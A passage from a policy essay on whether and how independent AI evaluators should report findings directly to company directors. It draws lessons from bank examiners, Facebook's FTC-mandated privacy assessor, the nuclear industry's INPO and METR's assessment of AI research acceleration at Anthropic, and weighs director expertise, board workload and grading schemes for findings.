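A better feature to copy from banking is that the examiner, not the bank, decides which findings are serious. Arrangement 3 would lose much of its value if management could decide that a finding was too minor for the evaluator's report. However, the Fed now gives banks some influence over this decision. If a bank discovers a problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will by default treat the problem as an observation. This rewards honesty, but an executive who acts quickly enough may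 keep a serious problem out of the formal findings that reach the board.

Guynn and Williams also set two rules for bank examiners that, if applied to AI evaluators, would make it harder for management to soften a report. Examiners have to describe a problem clearly enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is wrong and what a correction would look like. Their written criticisms should not differ materially from what they told the bank in an examination's final meeting. Under similar rules, an evaluator who told executives that nobody had monitored a model for three weeks would have to tell the directors the same thing, rather than report "incomplete coverage".

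The new principles weaken the last step of the process. If a bank's internal audit has confirmed a correction and examiners find the audit work satisfactory, the examiners normally rely on it instead of testing the correction again. The principles also bar them from keeping a finding open to see whether the correction lasts. Relying on internal audit saves effort, but at an AI company it would require an audit team that can tell whether a monitor works.

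### Facebook's privacy assessor

Facebook had an outside privacy assessor long before its board had a committee to receive the results. A 2012 FTC order required the company to commission an assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found the company's privacy controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of large numbers of users without their permission.

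In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, now Meta, and a much stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and lasts 20 years. The order required the company to create a privacy committee of independent directors. The committee and the FTC must both approve the choice of assessor, and the committee can remove the assessor. Every quarter, management briefs the committee on the privacy programme, and the committee also meets the assessor without management. The company pays the assessor, so this is close to Arrangement 5 with a regulator's veto added.

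The order also now requires the assessor to gather its own facts and test samples, and not to base its conclusions mainly on what management tells it. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The FTC receives the assessor's reports, so a director who ignores one knows that a regulator has a copy.

The new assessor was more critical than PwC had been. It found that the company had put the foundations of a privacy programme in place, but it also identified gaps and weaknesses. In May 2023 the FTC cited these when it proposed to tighten the order, arguing that their breadth and significance posed substantial risks to the public. It made two further allegations:

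- Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, because some children could reach unapproved contacts in group chats and video calls.
- Some app developers had kept access to users' private data after Facebook had promised to cut them off.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order. Meta called the proposal a "political stunt" and said the FTC had given it no chance to discuss the new allegations. It has also cited the billions of dollars it has spent on privacy since 2019. Meta then challenged the constitutionality of the FTC's proceeding in court, and in March 2024 a federal judge refused to halt the proceeding while that case continued. No one had yet ruled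 on whether the FTC's allegations were true.

The FTC changed the reporting line, the standard of evidence and its own control over the assessor at the same time, so any of these changes, and not only the private meetings, could have produced the more critical report. I suspect the standard of evidence mattered most, because an assessor who relies on management's word will have little to tell the directors in private.

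The case shows less about what the directors did with the information. The problems with Messenger Kids and app developers arose mostly before the committee began work, so they are poor evidence that it failed. The committee's minutes are not public, and it may have made management fix many things that the FTC never had to mention. The only consequence outsiders can see came from the FTC, which used the assessor's findings to seek tougher terms.

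Employees may be less open with an assessor if the company's regulator could later quote the report against the company. An AI company that gave evaluators' reports only to its directors would avoid some of this reticence, but it would also lose the pressure that comes from a regulator reading them.

Meta also signed the White House accord, so it is due to set up a similar committee for AI. It could largely reuse the terms of its privacy committee, including the private quarterly meetings. Its directors could reasonably ask Meta to explain any weaker terms for AI.

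### Nuclear plants and their peers

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years. They watch people work, compare this with the industry's best practice, and rate the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential.

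The utility's chief executive receives the results. No public rule gives the directors the full report or a private meeting with the team, so what they normally get is much less clear. Ordinarily, they probably depend on the chief executive to tell them, as in Arrangements 1 and 2.

INPO nonetheless has considerable influence. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes meetings at which the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare. A poor rating is embarrassing in front of these colleagues, who also have reason to care because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The industry's mutual insurer considers ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down, reinforces INPO's influence.

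Peer pressure did not work on every chief executive. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change enough. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, which reached the directors. The company's president and chief executive both left soon afterwards.

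Peach Bottom is good evidence for being able to bypass the chief executive. Years of reports to the person in charge had not solved a problem that person was partly responsible for. But by the time the letter arrived, the plant had been closed for months, at great expense, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. Directors might well have ignored the same letter if the plant had been running profitably.

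The industry's performance improved a great deal after 1979. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. This mainly measures reliability, although well-run plants tend to be both safer and more reliable. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say with much confidence how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) also associated a 10% increase in operating performance with the deregulation of electricity markets and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners.

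AI companies would find INPO's method hard to copy. In the 1980s most utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by letting a competent outsider from another utility walk around a plant. OpenAI would be much less willing to have Anthropic's engineers inspect its training runs. The comparison of ratings would be easier to copy, although the companies would first need to agree on what to rate. Independent evaluators could do the inspections, and each chief executive could see how the others had done.

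### Whether the recipient or the power mattered

At both Silicon Valley Bank and Peach Bottom, an outsider's criticism reached the directors. Top executives lost their jobs over Peach Bottom, while the findings at the bank accumulated. The main difference seems to be that the NRC had already imposed consequences on Philadelphia Electric for its failings, while the Fed was still drafting an agreement. Two cases can't prove this, and the two boards may have differed in other ways.

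Who receives a finding still matters, even when a regulator has the power to act on it. The NRC existed throughout the years when INPO's reports to Philadelphia Electric's management had too little effect. A regulator's threat helps only if someone inside the company is willing to respond, and a chief executive who created the problem may be the last to do so. Directors can replace the chief executive, but they need the finding to know that they should.

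Most AI evaluators lack enforcement power. Apollo Research can't fine OpenAI or close its data centres, so in this respect it is weaker than a bank examiner. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release after reading Apollo Research's report, but would face little outside pressure to do so.

A company can create some of this pressure itself. Its directors could adopt a rule like the one the FTC proposed for Meta, under which the company would not release a new model until the evaluator confirmed in writing that the company had kept the promises in its safety framework. A company may reasonably hesitate to let one outside organisation stop a product, particularly if the evaluator could be wrong. A milder version would let the committee approve the release anyway if it sent the evaluator its reasons in writing. Management could then no longer ignore the finding and release the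 model, and the directors would be on record as having approved the release.

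## Whether directors can understand technical findings

Directors don't need training in machine learning to understand why three weeks without monitoring is a problem. But some of an evaluator's most important findings are estimates, and their implications can be hard to judge. For example, if an evaluator reports that AI has roughly doubled the pace of a company's research, with wide uncertainty, a director might not know whether to treat this as good news or as a reason to call an emergency meeting.

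The objection to direct reporting is strongest for estimates like this. Directors who can't judge such an estimate may ignore it, or overreact and hold back a safe model at great cost. A conscientious director will probably ask an executive what it means. The executive's explanation then determines what the board believes, so a company that adopts Arrangement 3 ends up close to Arrangement 1. The directors might even be worse off than before, because they would think they had heard from somebody independent.

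### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A report that METR published on 5 November 2026 shows how hard it can be for directors to understand technical findings. It concerns the speed of Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause of the faster improvement, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. The worry is that better models will help build still better ones, until progress is too fast for anyone to check the results.

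METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's staff and internal data. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which are those whose results a computer or another model can grade. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

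The main evidence METR could publish is a single score that combines many tests, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. How fast that score has risen since October 2025 depends a good deal on how one does the sums:

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| The 95% confidence interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
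| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the recent acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is presumably too low.

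METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. Directors could reasonably expect an unredacted copy, which would give them better evidence but also more material that they could misunderstand.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. A director who read only one of these findings could come away too reassured or too alarmed.

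### What a director would have to know

To judge the estimate, a director would need to understand several technical points:

- **What the score measures.** Most of the tests have clear answers. Much of research doesn't, so a model could improve quickly on the tests while helping less with the decision of what to try next.
- **What "twice as fast" refers to.** METR compared recent progress with a 19-month period, but Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose, to invent a number, that this fastest rate was 20% above the average in METR's period. Doubling the average would then be only 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67 times the fastest rate, and Anthropic would still be below its threshold.
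- **What the confidence interval leaves out.** It covers uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover the choice of which models to include.
- **How much of the acceleration AI caused.** If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then on a simple reading AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The 80% is itself a guess.
- **Why staff can speed up more than the company does.** In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they still have to wait for experiments to run, and many experiments fail.

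People who follow the subject closely have trouble with some of these details. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, describes the comparison as one with the previous twelve months. Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe the pace as twice as fast as a year ago. Neither account mentions that METR's comparison period began in March 2024. The omission hardly matters in a news story, but it could matter to a board deciding whether the company has crossed a threshold of exactly 2.

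Specialists also disagree about what the evidence means. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This was a quick forum post, but it shows how much the interpretation depends on which trend is fitted to the scores. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that a hurried reader could easily confuse. He thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

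Ordinary directors could not settle how fast Anthropic is progressing, as the objection says, but they may not need to. Boards regularly decide what to do about a lawsuit without knowing who will win it. Similarly, the directors would have to decide whether to act as though the company had crossed its threshold. To do that, they mainly need to know that the evidence is closely balanced and understand the consequences of being wrong either way.

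### Questions any director can ask

Several of the most useful questions about METR's work require no mathematics. The answers below come from METR's reports and from the accounts by Bot Mutiny and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

| Question | What a director would have learned |
| --- | --- |
| How sure are you? | Not very. METR would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and its team was not unanimous. |
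| What were you not shown? | METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. |
| Does this match what management has said? | Only partly. METR thought that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration. |
| What could you gain or lose? | METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. Criticising the redactions could affect METR's future access. |
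| What would you do? | METR thought the threshold plausibly crossed, but the board would still have to ask what the company should now do differently. |

Anthropic dropped the check on the division of computing power midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A director with no technical background could pursue this effectively by asking management for the reason and whether anyone will do the check later. The reason may be an ordinary one, such as a shortage of time.

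The answer to the third question shows how a finding can lose detail when executives explain it. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, although a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public version was defensible, but it omitted how close the company was to a factor of 2.

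This doesn't show that Anthropic misled its directors, who may well have read the private version. Management did not dispute METR's findings much. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If the directors had asked him what the report meant, he would probably have given them a fair answer, but they could not have known it was fair without also hearing from METR.

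### Putting an expert on the board

The obvious remedy is to appoint a director who understands the subject. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 encouraged this for accounting by requiring listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, why. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition of "financial expert" that centred on accounting experience, but then adopted a broader one under which a former chief executive who had supervised a chief financial officer could also qualify.

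Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, tested whether investors thought the difference mattered. For 702 outside directors appointed to audit committees before the rule took effect, they measured how each company's share price moved over three days, relative to its expected movement. Prices rose when the new director was an accounting expert and showed no reaction when the director had other financial expertise. The rise occurred mainly at companies that were already relatively well governed.

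Share prices reflect what investors expected from these directors, not what the directors achieved. Still, the result suggests that an AI company should be careful about what it counts as expertise. Someone who has run a cloud-computing business knows a lot about AI as a product but may never have had to judge whether a test result is meaningful. And if expertise helps mostly where governance is already good, adding an expert won't do much for a board that doesn't want to hear bad news.

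In March 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the proposal from the final rules in July 2023 after accepting the argument that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee technical matters without being specialists. The final rules still require companies to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risks and what relevant expertise management has.

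The SEC's reasoning is the best official answer to the claim that directors must be experts, but it fits cybersecurity better than frontier AI. On cybersecurity, a generalist director can rely on the company's security staff and on fairly settled professional practice. Both help less when a finding is about the executives themselves and specialists still dispute how to measure the risk.

Few boards have much AI expertise, although the figures depend on the definition:

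| Source | Companies or directors covered | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) | S&P 500 companies | 13% had at least one director with AI-related expertise |
| MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* | Large and mid-sized companies in developed markets | 25% had at least one AI expert in June 2025, up from 15% in December 2021 |
| Weill, Woerner and Banner, in *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance* | Large companies | 26% of boards were "savvy" about AI and other new technologies by 2024 |
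| PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) | About 600 directors of US public companies | 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills |

Boards don't seem to treat their lack of technical expertise as urgent. In the PwC survey, 81% of directors rated a candidate's fit with the board's culture as very important, against 27% for specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. The Conference Board's *Fewer Fresh Faces are Entering Corporate Boardrooms* (2026) reports that the share of new directors who have never sat on a board is shrinking, and most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model would be first-time directors.

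These surveys mostly cover ordinary companies, and frontier developers can probably do better. For example, a machine-learning professor has chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But if a board appoints only one expert, the other directors may stop thinking about the subject and defer to that person. The SEC has said that naming a financial expert to an audit committee does not reduce the other members' duties, but a rule cannot make them challenge the only specialist.

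This deference is especially risky when experts disagree. METR's own team did not agree on its estimate, but a board with one expert would hear only one interpretation. The board might conclude that the company was safely below its threshold if that director shared dprkay's view of the chart, or the opposite if the director shared Cotra's.

Having several knowledgeable directors would help. In a 2019 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Weill and Woerner, defined a digitally savvy board as one with three or more such directors, according to *The Secrets of AI Savvy Boards* (Overby, 2025). Three directors would be most of a typical committee, and the company would still need some members who understand law, finance and how to run an organisation. MSCI found that only 14% of boards had effectively integrated their AI expertise by mid-2025, so some companies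 that had recruited an expert were making little use of one.

### Hiring an adviser for the committee

A committee could instead hire an adviser to read the evaluator's report, much as an audit committee can hire its own experts at the company's expense. Without repeating the evaluator's eleven weeks of work, the adviser might be able to tell the directors within a few days which conclusions the evidence supports and which questions to put to management.

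Suitable advisers for directors are hard to find, because few people evaluate frontier models full time and many of them work for organisations that need the companies' cooperation. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have supplied it with access and tokens (units of model use). If METR advised Google's directors on how far to trust a rival evaluator, somebody would probably question its motives. A university adviser may have fewer such ties, but could have research funding from the same companies or hope to work for one of them.

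The committee could reduce the problem by asking the adviser to disclose every tie to the company and the evaluator, and to accept no other work from either for a year or two. These conditions would put off some good candidates. The directors would still be relying on someone else's interpretation, but at least the adviser would not be explaining a finding about their own conduct.

Some directors will ask an AI model to explain technical findings. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that boards already use AI to summarise papers and challenge management, often without a formal policy. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI is beginning to narrow the gap between what executives and directors know. A model could explain a confidence interval to a director at any hour. But directors of a frontier company might use the company's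 own model. Anthropic's directors would then be asking Claude to interpret a report on how much Claude was speeding up Anthropic's research. A model from another developer would avoid that conflict, but the company would have to be willing to give it an unredacted report containing trade secrets.

### Grading findings in plain words

Financial auditors make their conclusions easy to understand by using a few standard opinions. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects, a qualified opinion means they are fair apart from a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are not fair. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. AI evaluators could use a similar system, so that directors could see at once whether a report was good or bad news.

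A single grade would have badly misrepresented an earlier review of Anthropic. METR (2026) examined the company's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was not enough to establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

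METR's report needed two grades, one for how large the risk was and one for how well the company had shown it. Directors who saw only a passing grade for the conclusion might not have learned that the company's reasoning was weak, and a failing grade for the evidence alone might have made them think the model was dangerous. The evidence grade is arguably more useful to a board, because a company that reaches the right answer by a bad method may get the next one wrong.

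Grades can also make an uncertain finding look precise. If the best estimate of the acceleration is about 2 and the threshold is 2, then whether the company has crossed it is not far from a coin toss. A report marked "threshold not crossed" would hide that, and so would one marked "threshold crossed". Evaluators can partly avoid this by giving a range and saying what they would do differently at each end of it. For directors, METR's findings might fit into a paragraph like this one, with invented wording:

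> Your models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, though the true multiple could easily be 1.3 or 3. You may have crossed your own warning threshold. We did not test your unreleased models, and you cancelled one of our planned checks. We think AI is the main cause of the speed-up, but that is a judgement, and some of your staff disagree.

A director could read the one-paragraph summary in half a minute. It leaves out the index, the confidence interval and the figure of 1.4, which an expert would want, so the full report should come with it. The evaluator should write the summary, because an executive could change its meaning by deleting the word "easily".

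### Hearing from the evaluator in person

A director can misunderstand even a well-written paragraph. In a private session (Arrangement 4), the evaluator could correct the misunderstanding on the spot, for example if a director said, "So your finding is that we are over the line." The director would also learn things that few people put in writing, such as which of the report's caveats worry the evaluator and which are there for completeness.

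This seems the most useful of the four remedies and takes little effort, but directors who can't assess the evidence may judge the speaker instead. They could easily find a confident evaluator with a weak finding more convincing than a hesitant one with a strong finding, and good researchers are often hesitant. Asking "How sure are you?" helps only if evaluators answer honestly and can judge their own certainty reasonably well.

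Directors can check the evaluator's judgement over time by asking it to write down what it expects to find before each assessment. Management could do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A director could count that against METR's foresight, but it also makes the finding of acceleration somewhat more credible, because METR was less likely to have gone looking for it.

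The directors should also hear management's response, since the evaluator may have misread the company's data. They could hold the private session first, then bring both sides together and ask each where the other is most likely to be right. In METR's case, the two sides would probably have agreed on most things, and the directors could have spent the hour on what the company should do if the true figure turned out to be 3.

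## Whether directors would be given too much to read

A committee can find an hour to discuss one evaluator's report, but a frontier company may have several evaluators working at once, as OpenAI does. Directors work part-time, so each report takes time from other subjects, and a board that receives everything may miss the most important finding. This is a good reason not to send directors every finding, but a much weaker reason to withhold the serious ones, which are probably few enough to read. Someone has to decide which findings are serious, though, and if management decides, directors will again hear only what management selects.

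### How much time directors have

Directors of American public companies spend an average of 242 hours a year on their board duties, including travel, according to the 2024 *Director Pulse Survey* by Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits executives and directors. An earlier edition gave 321 hours, but relied on a follow-up survey of only 95 directors. These averages amount to roughly five or six hours a week.

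Spencer Stuart (2025) found from company filings that S&P 500 boards met an average of 7.1 times in the 2025 proxy year, down from 8.1 a decade earlier. Their audit committees met an average of 8.1 times in the 2025 proxy year.

The average set of board papers was 220 pages long in 2025, 27% longer than in 2019, according to Pantelides (2026) in *Effective board reporting*. Directors reportedly still allow about four hours to read it, or 65 seconds a page. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (2025) reports that directors of the largest companies get nearly 600 pages a month, including committee papers. Board Intelligence, where Pantelides works, sells tools for preparing board papers, so it has an interest in finding them too long. But Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports that half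 of the organisations in an American study, which Board Intelligence also helped to produce, had heard from their own directors that the papers were too long.

Not all directors feel overwhelmed. In the 2024 Spencer Stuart survey, 74% said they had enough meeting time to cover the important topics, although 41% wanted to spend more of that time on AI.

### What happens when directors have too much to do

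The best-known academic argument that boards can't keep up is *Are boards designed to fail?*, a 2016 review by Steven Boivie, Michael Bednar, Ruth Aguilera and Joel Andrus. They argue that even capable, well-motivated directors are unlikely to monitor a large company effectively all year round. From almost 300 articles they drew ten barriers:

- Three concern the individual director: a demanding main job, a job unlike the company's business, and too many complex commitments elsewhere.
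- Five concern the board as a group: its size, how seldom it meets, differences between directors that make communication harder, a habit of deferring to executives, and a powerful chief executive.
- Two concern the company: its size and its complexity.

FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016) gives the example of General Electric, whose part-time directors met 13 times in 2015 to oversee a company with more than 300,000 employees. Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016) quotes the same writers' view that some companies may be "too big to monitor".

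However, Boivie and his co-authors think boards can work well for short periods, such as when they replace a chief executive or consider an acquisition. Deciding whether to release a model despite a serious safety finding is a similar task, because it has a set date, a few options and large consequences. Following test scores all year is the kind of work they expect boards to do badly. Their argument therefore supports sending directors a few findings tied to decisions rather than copying them in on everything.

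The harm done by overwork is hard to measure because the best directors tend to get the most offers of board seats. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) avoided this problem in *Distracted Directors* by studying deaths. When an independent director of one company dies, colleagues on the same committee usually have to take on more work. Some of those colleagues also sit on the board of a second company, where the only change is that one director has less time.

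The researchers identified 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007. After sudden deaths, the second company's shares fell by 1.55% on average if its director had served on a committee with the person who died. If the two had only shared a board, the shares rose by 0.19%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee. The quality of the affected companies' reported earnings also declined and their chief executives extracted more pay, which suggests that directors were monitoring less closely.

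Renjie and Verwijmeren's *Director attention and firm value* studied directors distracted by trouble in an unrelated industry where they held another board seat. These directors attended fewer meetings, and the companies they neglected lost value.

Both studies support the objection's premise that directors' attention is limited and valuable. But taking over a dead colleague's committee work is a much bigger burden than reading a few extra pages from an evaluator, so neither study shows that direct reporting would do similar harm. They also suggest that an AI company should choose committee members with few other board seats.

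*Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) argues that meeting time is even scarcer than reading time. Better summaries can reduce directors' reading, but they can't add time for all the directors to discuss a problem together. New duties don't necessarily bring new meetings. Lockheed Martin's governance committee, for example, met four times a year both before and after it took on environmental and social issues in 2018. The paper also finds that boards give too much attention to whatever regulators and investors are watching, partly to protect themselves from criticism.

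They want regulators to stop requiring boards to involve themselves in particular risks, and courts to set a high threshold for what directors must oversee. The Federal Reserve reasoned similarly when it told examiners to send banks fewer formal findings. If an AI company added evaluators' reports to an already full board agenda, directors would probably discuss everything on it less well.

But Shapira and colleagues also point out that overload makes it easier for managers to hide damaging information. They cite a survey in which 42% of respondents said management's papers were not up-front enough about bad news. An executive can disclose the three unmonitored weeks on page 180 of a 220-page pack, where a director who has 65 seconds to read each page may well miss them. A one-page letter from the evaluator would be much harder to overlook. It could also replace some of management's pages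 on the same subject, so direct reporting might leave directors with less to read.

### Estimating the number of findings

The Belfer Center's count of published findings about frontier models, which covers 42 months, gives a rough idea of how much directors would have to read. The last column uses an invented figure of one hour for a director to read and discuss each finding.

| Published findings | A month | A quarter | Share of a director's 242 hours a year |
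| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,120, across all developers | 27 | 80 | 132% |
| The 179 that met the criteria for significant risk | 4 | 13 | 21% |
| A quarter of those 179, as one company's possible share | 1 | 3 | 5% |

A director who tried to follow every published finding would have little time for anything else. Sorting by severity removes 84% of the findings, which solves most of the problem. The 13 significant findings that remain each quarter are spread across the industry, so an average company's directors would see only a few.

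The true load could be much higher, because the Belfer Center counted only published findings, and embedded assessors and compliance reviewers will report much of their work privately. Suppose a company with 25% of the significant findings also gets four private ones for every published one. Its directors would then receive about 16 findings every three months, which would take 64 hours a year. That is too much to ask of every board member, but reasonable for a committee. In the earlier Spencer Stuart survey, 43% of public-company directors who answered the question spent six or more hours a month on audit committee work, which is at least 72 hours a year.

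The rate of significant findings may also be rising. If it had grown steadily from zero over the 42 months, it would now be twice the average, and this company's committee would have 32 findings to review each quarter. The committee would then have to raise its threshold or spend less than an hour on each.

The number of significant findings will also vary a lot between companies. A developer that few outsiders test may have none for a year, which is only weak evidence that it is safe. And a committee might judge significance differently from the Belfer Center's researchers, especially if it wants to hear about every broken promise.

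### Who does the sorting

Removing 84% of the findings means that someone withholds about five out of every six from the directors. If that person is an executive, management is again filtering what the board sees, though with a better reason than before.

Boards already rely heavily on others to sort their reading, and much of this work falls to the corporate secretary, the officer who organises board meetings and papers. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) describes corporate secretaries as curators who help management determine what directors need to know. One told researchers, "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there." At other organisations, the secretary has much less control. A participant in one of Pantelides' discussions said that the secretary's team just collected the papers and left the checking to executives, who generally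 had no time for it.

An AI company could give the job to one of three groups.

Management knows the most about the context, so it can tell when an alarming result came from a system the company has already shut down, or when two evaluators have found the same fault. But it shouldn't grade compliance findings, which are about its own conduct.

The evaluator has no failure to hide, and it knows how strong the evidence is. It may still grade too harshly, to make its work look important or to avoid blame if something goes wrong. It may also grade too gently if it wants another contract. Written criteria would limit both biases, particularly if the committee approved them before the work began. But each evaluator sees only its own findings. If four evaluators each found a small gap in monitoring, they might not realise that the gaps together left a model entirely unmonitored.

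Staff who work for the committee could see that pattern. They might come from internal audit, or be one or two people the committee can hire and dismiss. They could merge duplicate findings, chase late replies from management and tell directors which findings conflict. They would also cost money, and qualified people are scarce. If they could hold a finding back, they would become another layer where it could get lost.

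The most sensible arrangement is probably for the evaluator to grade how serious each finding is and committee staff to combine the results. Management could add a written objection but not change the grade. This follows bank supervision, where the examiner decides what counts as serious.

Directors should also get a list of the findings they were not sent in full, with one line for each. A company that accounted for a quarter of all published findings would have about 20 lines every three months. A director could pick two at random and ask the evaluator to explain why they were minor. That would take ten minutes and would make it riskier for anyone to hide a serious finding among the minor ones.

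### The three grades that auditors use

Financial auditors already sort one kind of bad news this way. When they find a weakness in a company's controls over its accounts, such as a missing approval or a skipped check, they give it one of three grades. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) sets out the American rules.

| Grade | What it means | Whom the auditor must tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficiency | A control doesn't allow staff to prevent or catch errors in the accounts in good time | Management, in writing. The auditor also lets the audit committee know that it has done so. |
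| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting | Management and the audit committee, in writing |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will get through | Management and the audit committee, in writing, before the auditor issues its report |

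Investors also learn about the most serious grade, because companies must disclose material weaknesses in their public filings (CFGI, *CFO's Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses*). Executives have no discretion to withhold findings in either of the top two grades from the audit committee.

The grades depend on what could go wrong, so a control can have a material weakness even if the accounts turn out to be correct. This approach suits AI better than banking's new test of financial harm. The rules also require the auditor to consider whether several small deficiencies add up to a large one.

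The middle grade is rather circular, since it amounts to "serious enough to tell the committee". Auditors can fill it in from long practice, but AI evaluators need more concrete definitions. The following scheme is an illustration, not an existing standard:

| Grade | What it would cover | Whom the evaluator would tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor finding | A lapse that breaks no promise in the safety framework and that another safeguard would probably catch | Management, in writing. The committee sees one line in a quarterly list. |
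| Significant finding | A broken promise in the framework, or a refusal of access that leaves an important conclusion in doubt | The committee and management at the same time, in writing |
| Critical finding | A reasonable possibility that the company's safeguards would fail to prevent or notice serious harm | The full board and management at the same time, in writing, before any release that the finding affects |

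Under this scheme, the three unmonitored weeks would be at least a significant finding, because the company had promised to monitor every test. They would be a critical finding if the same fault could switch off monitoring for the company's other models. Management could argue in its objection that one quiet test hardly mattered, and the directors would read both views.

Most disagreements would probably be about the line between significant and critical findings, where "reasonable possibility" leaves room for judgement. The committee could reduce these disagreements by asking each evaluator to grade five invented cases before it starts work. If one evaluator called a case minor and another called it critical, the committee could clarify the definitions before anyone had a stake in a real finding.

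### Findings that can't wait for the next meeting

A well-graded finding can still reach directors too late. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. Releases are now sometimes only weeks apart, while a quarterly committee meets every 13 weeks.

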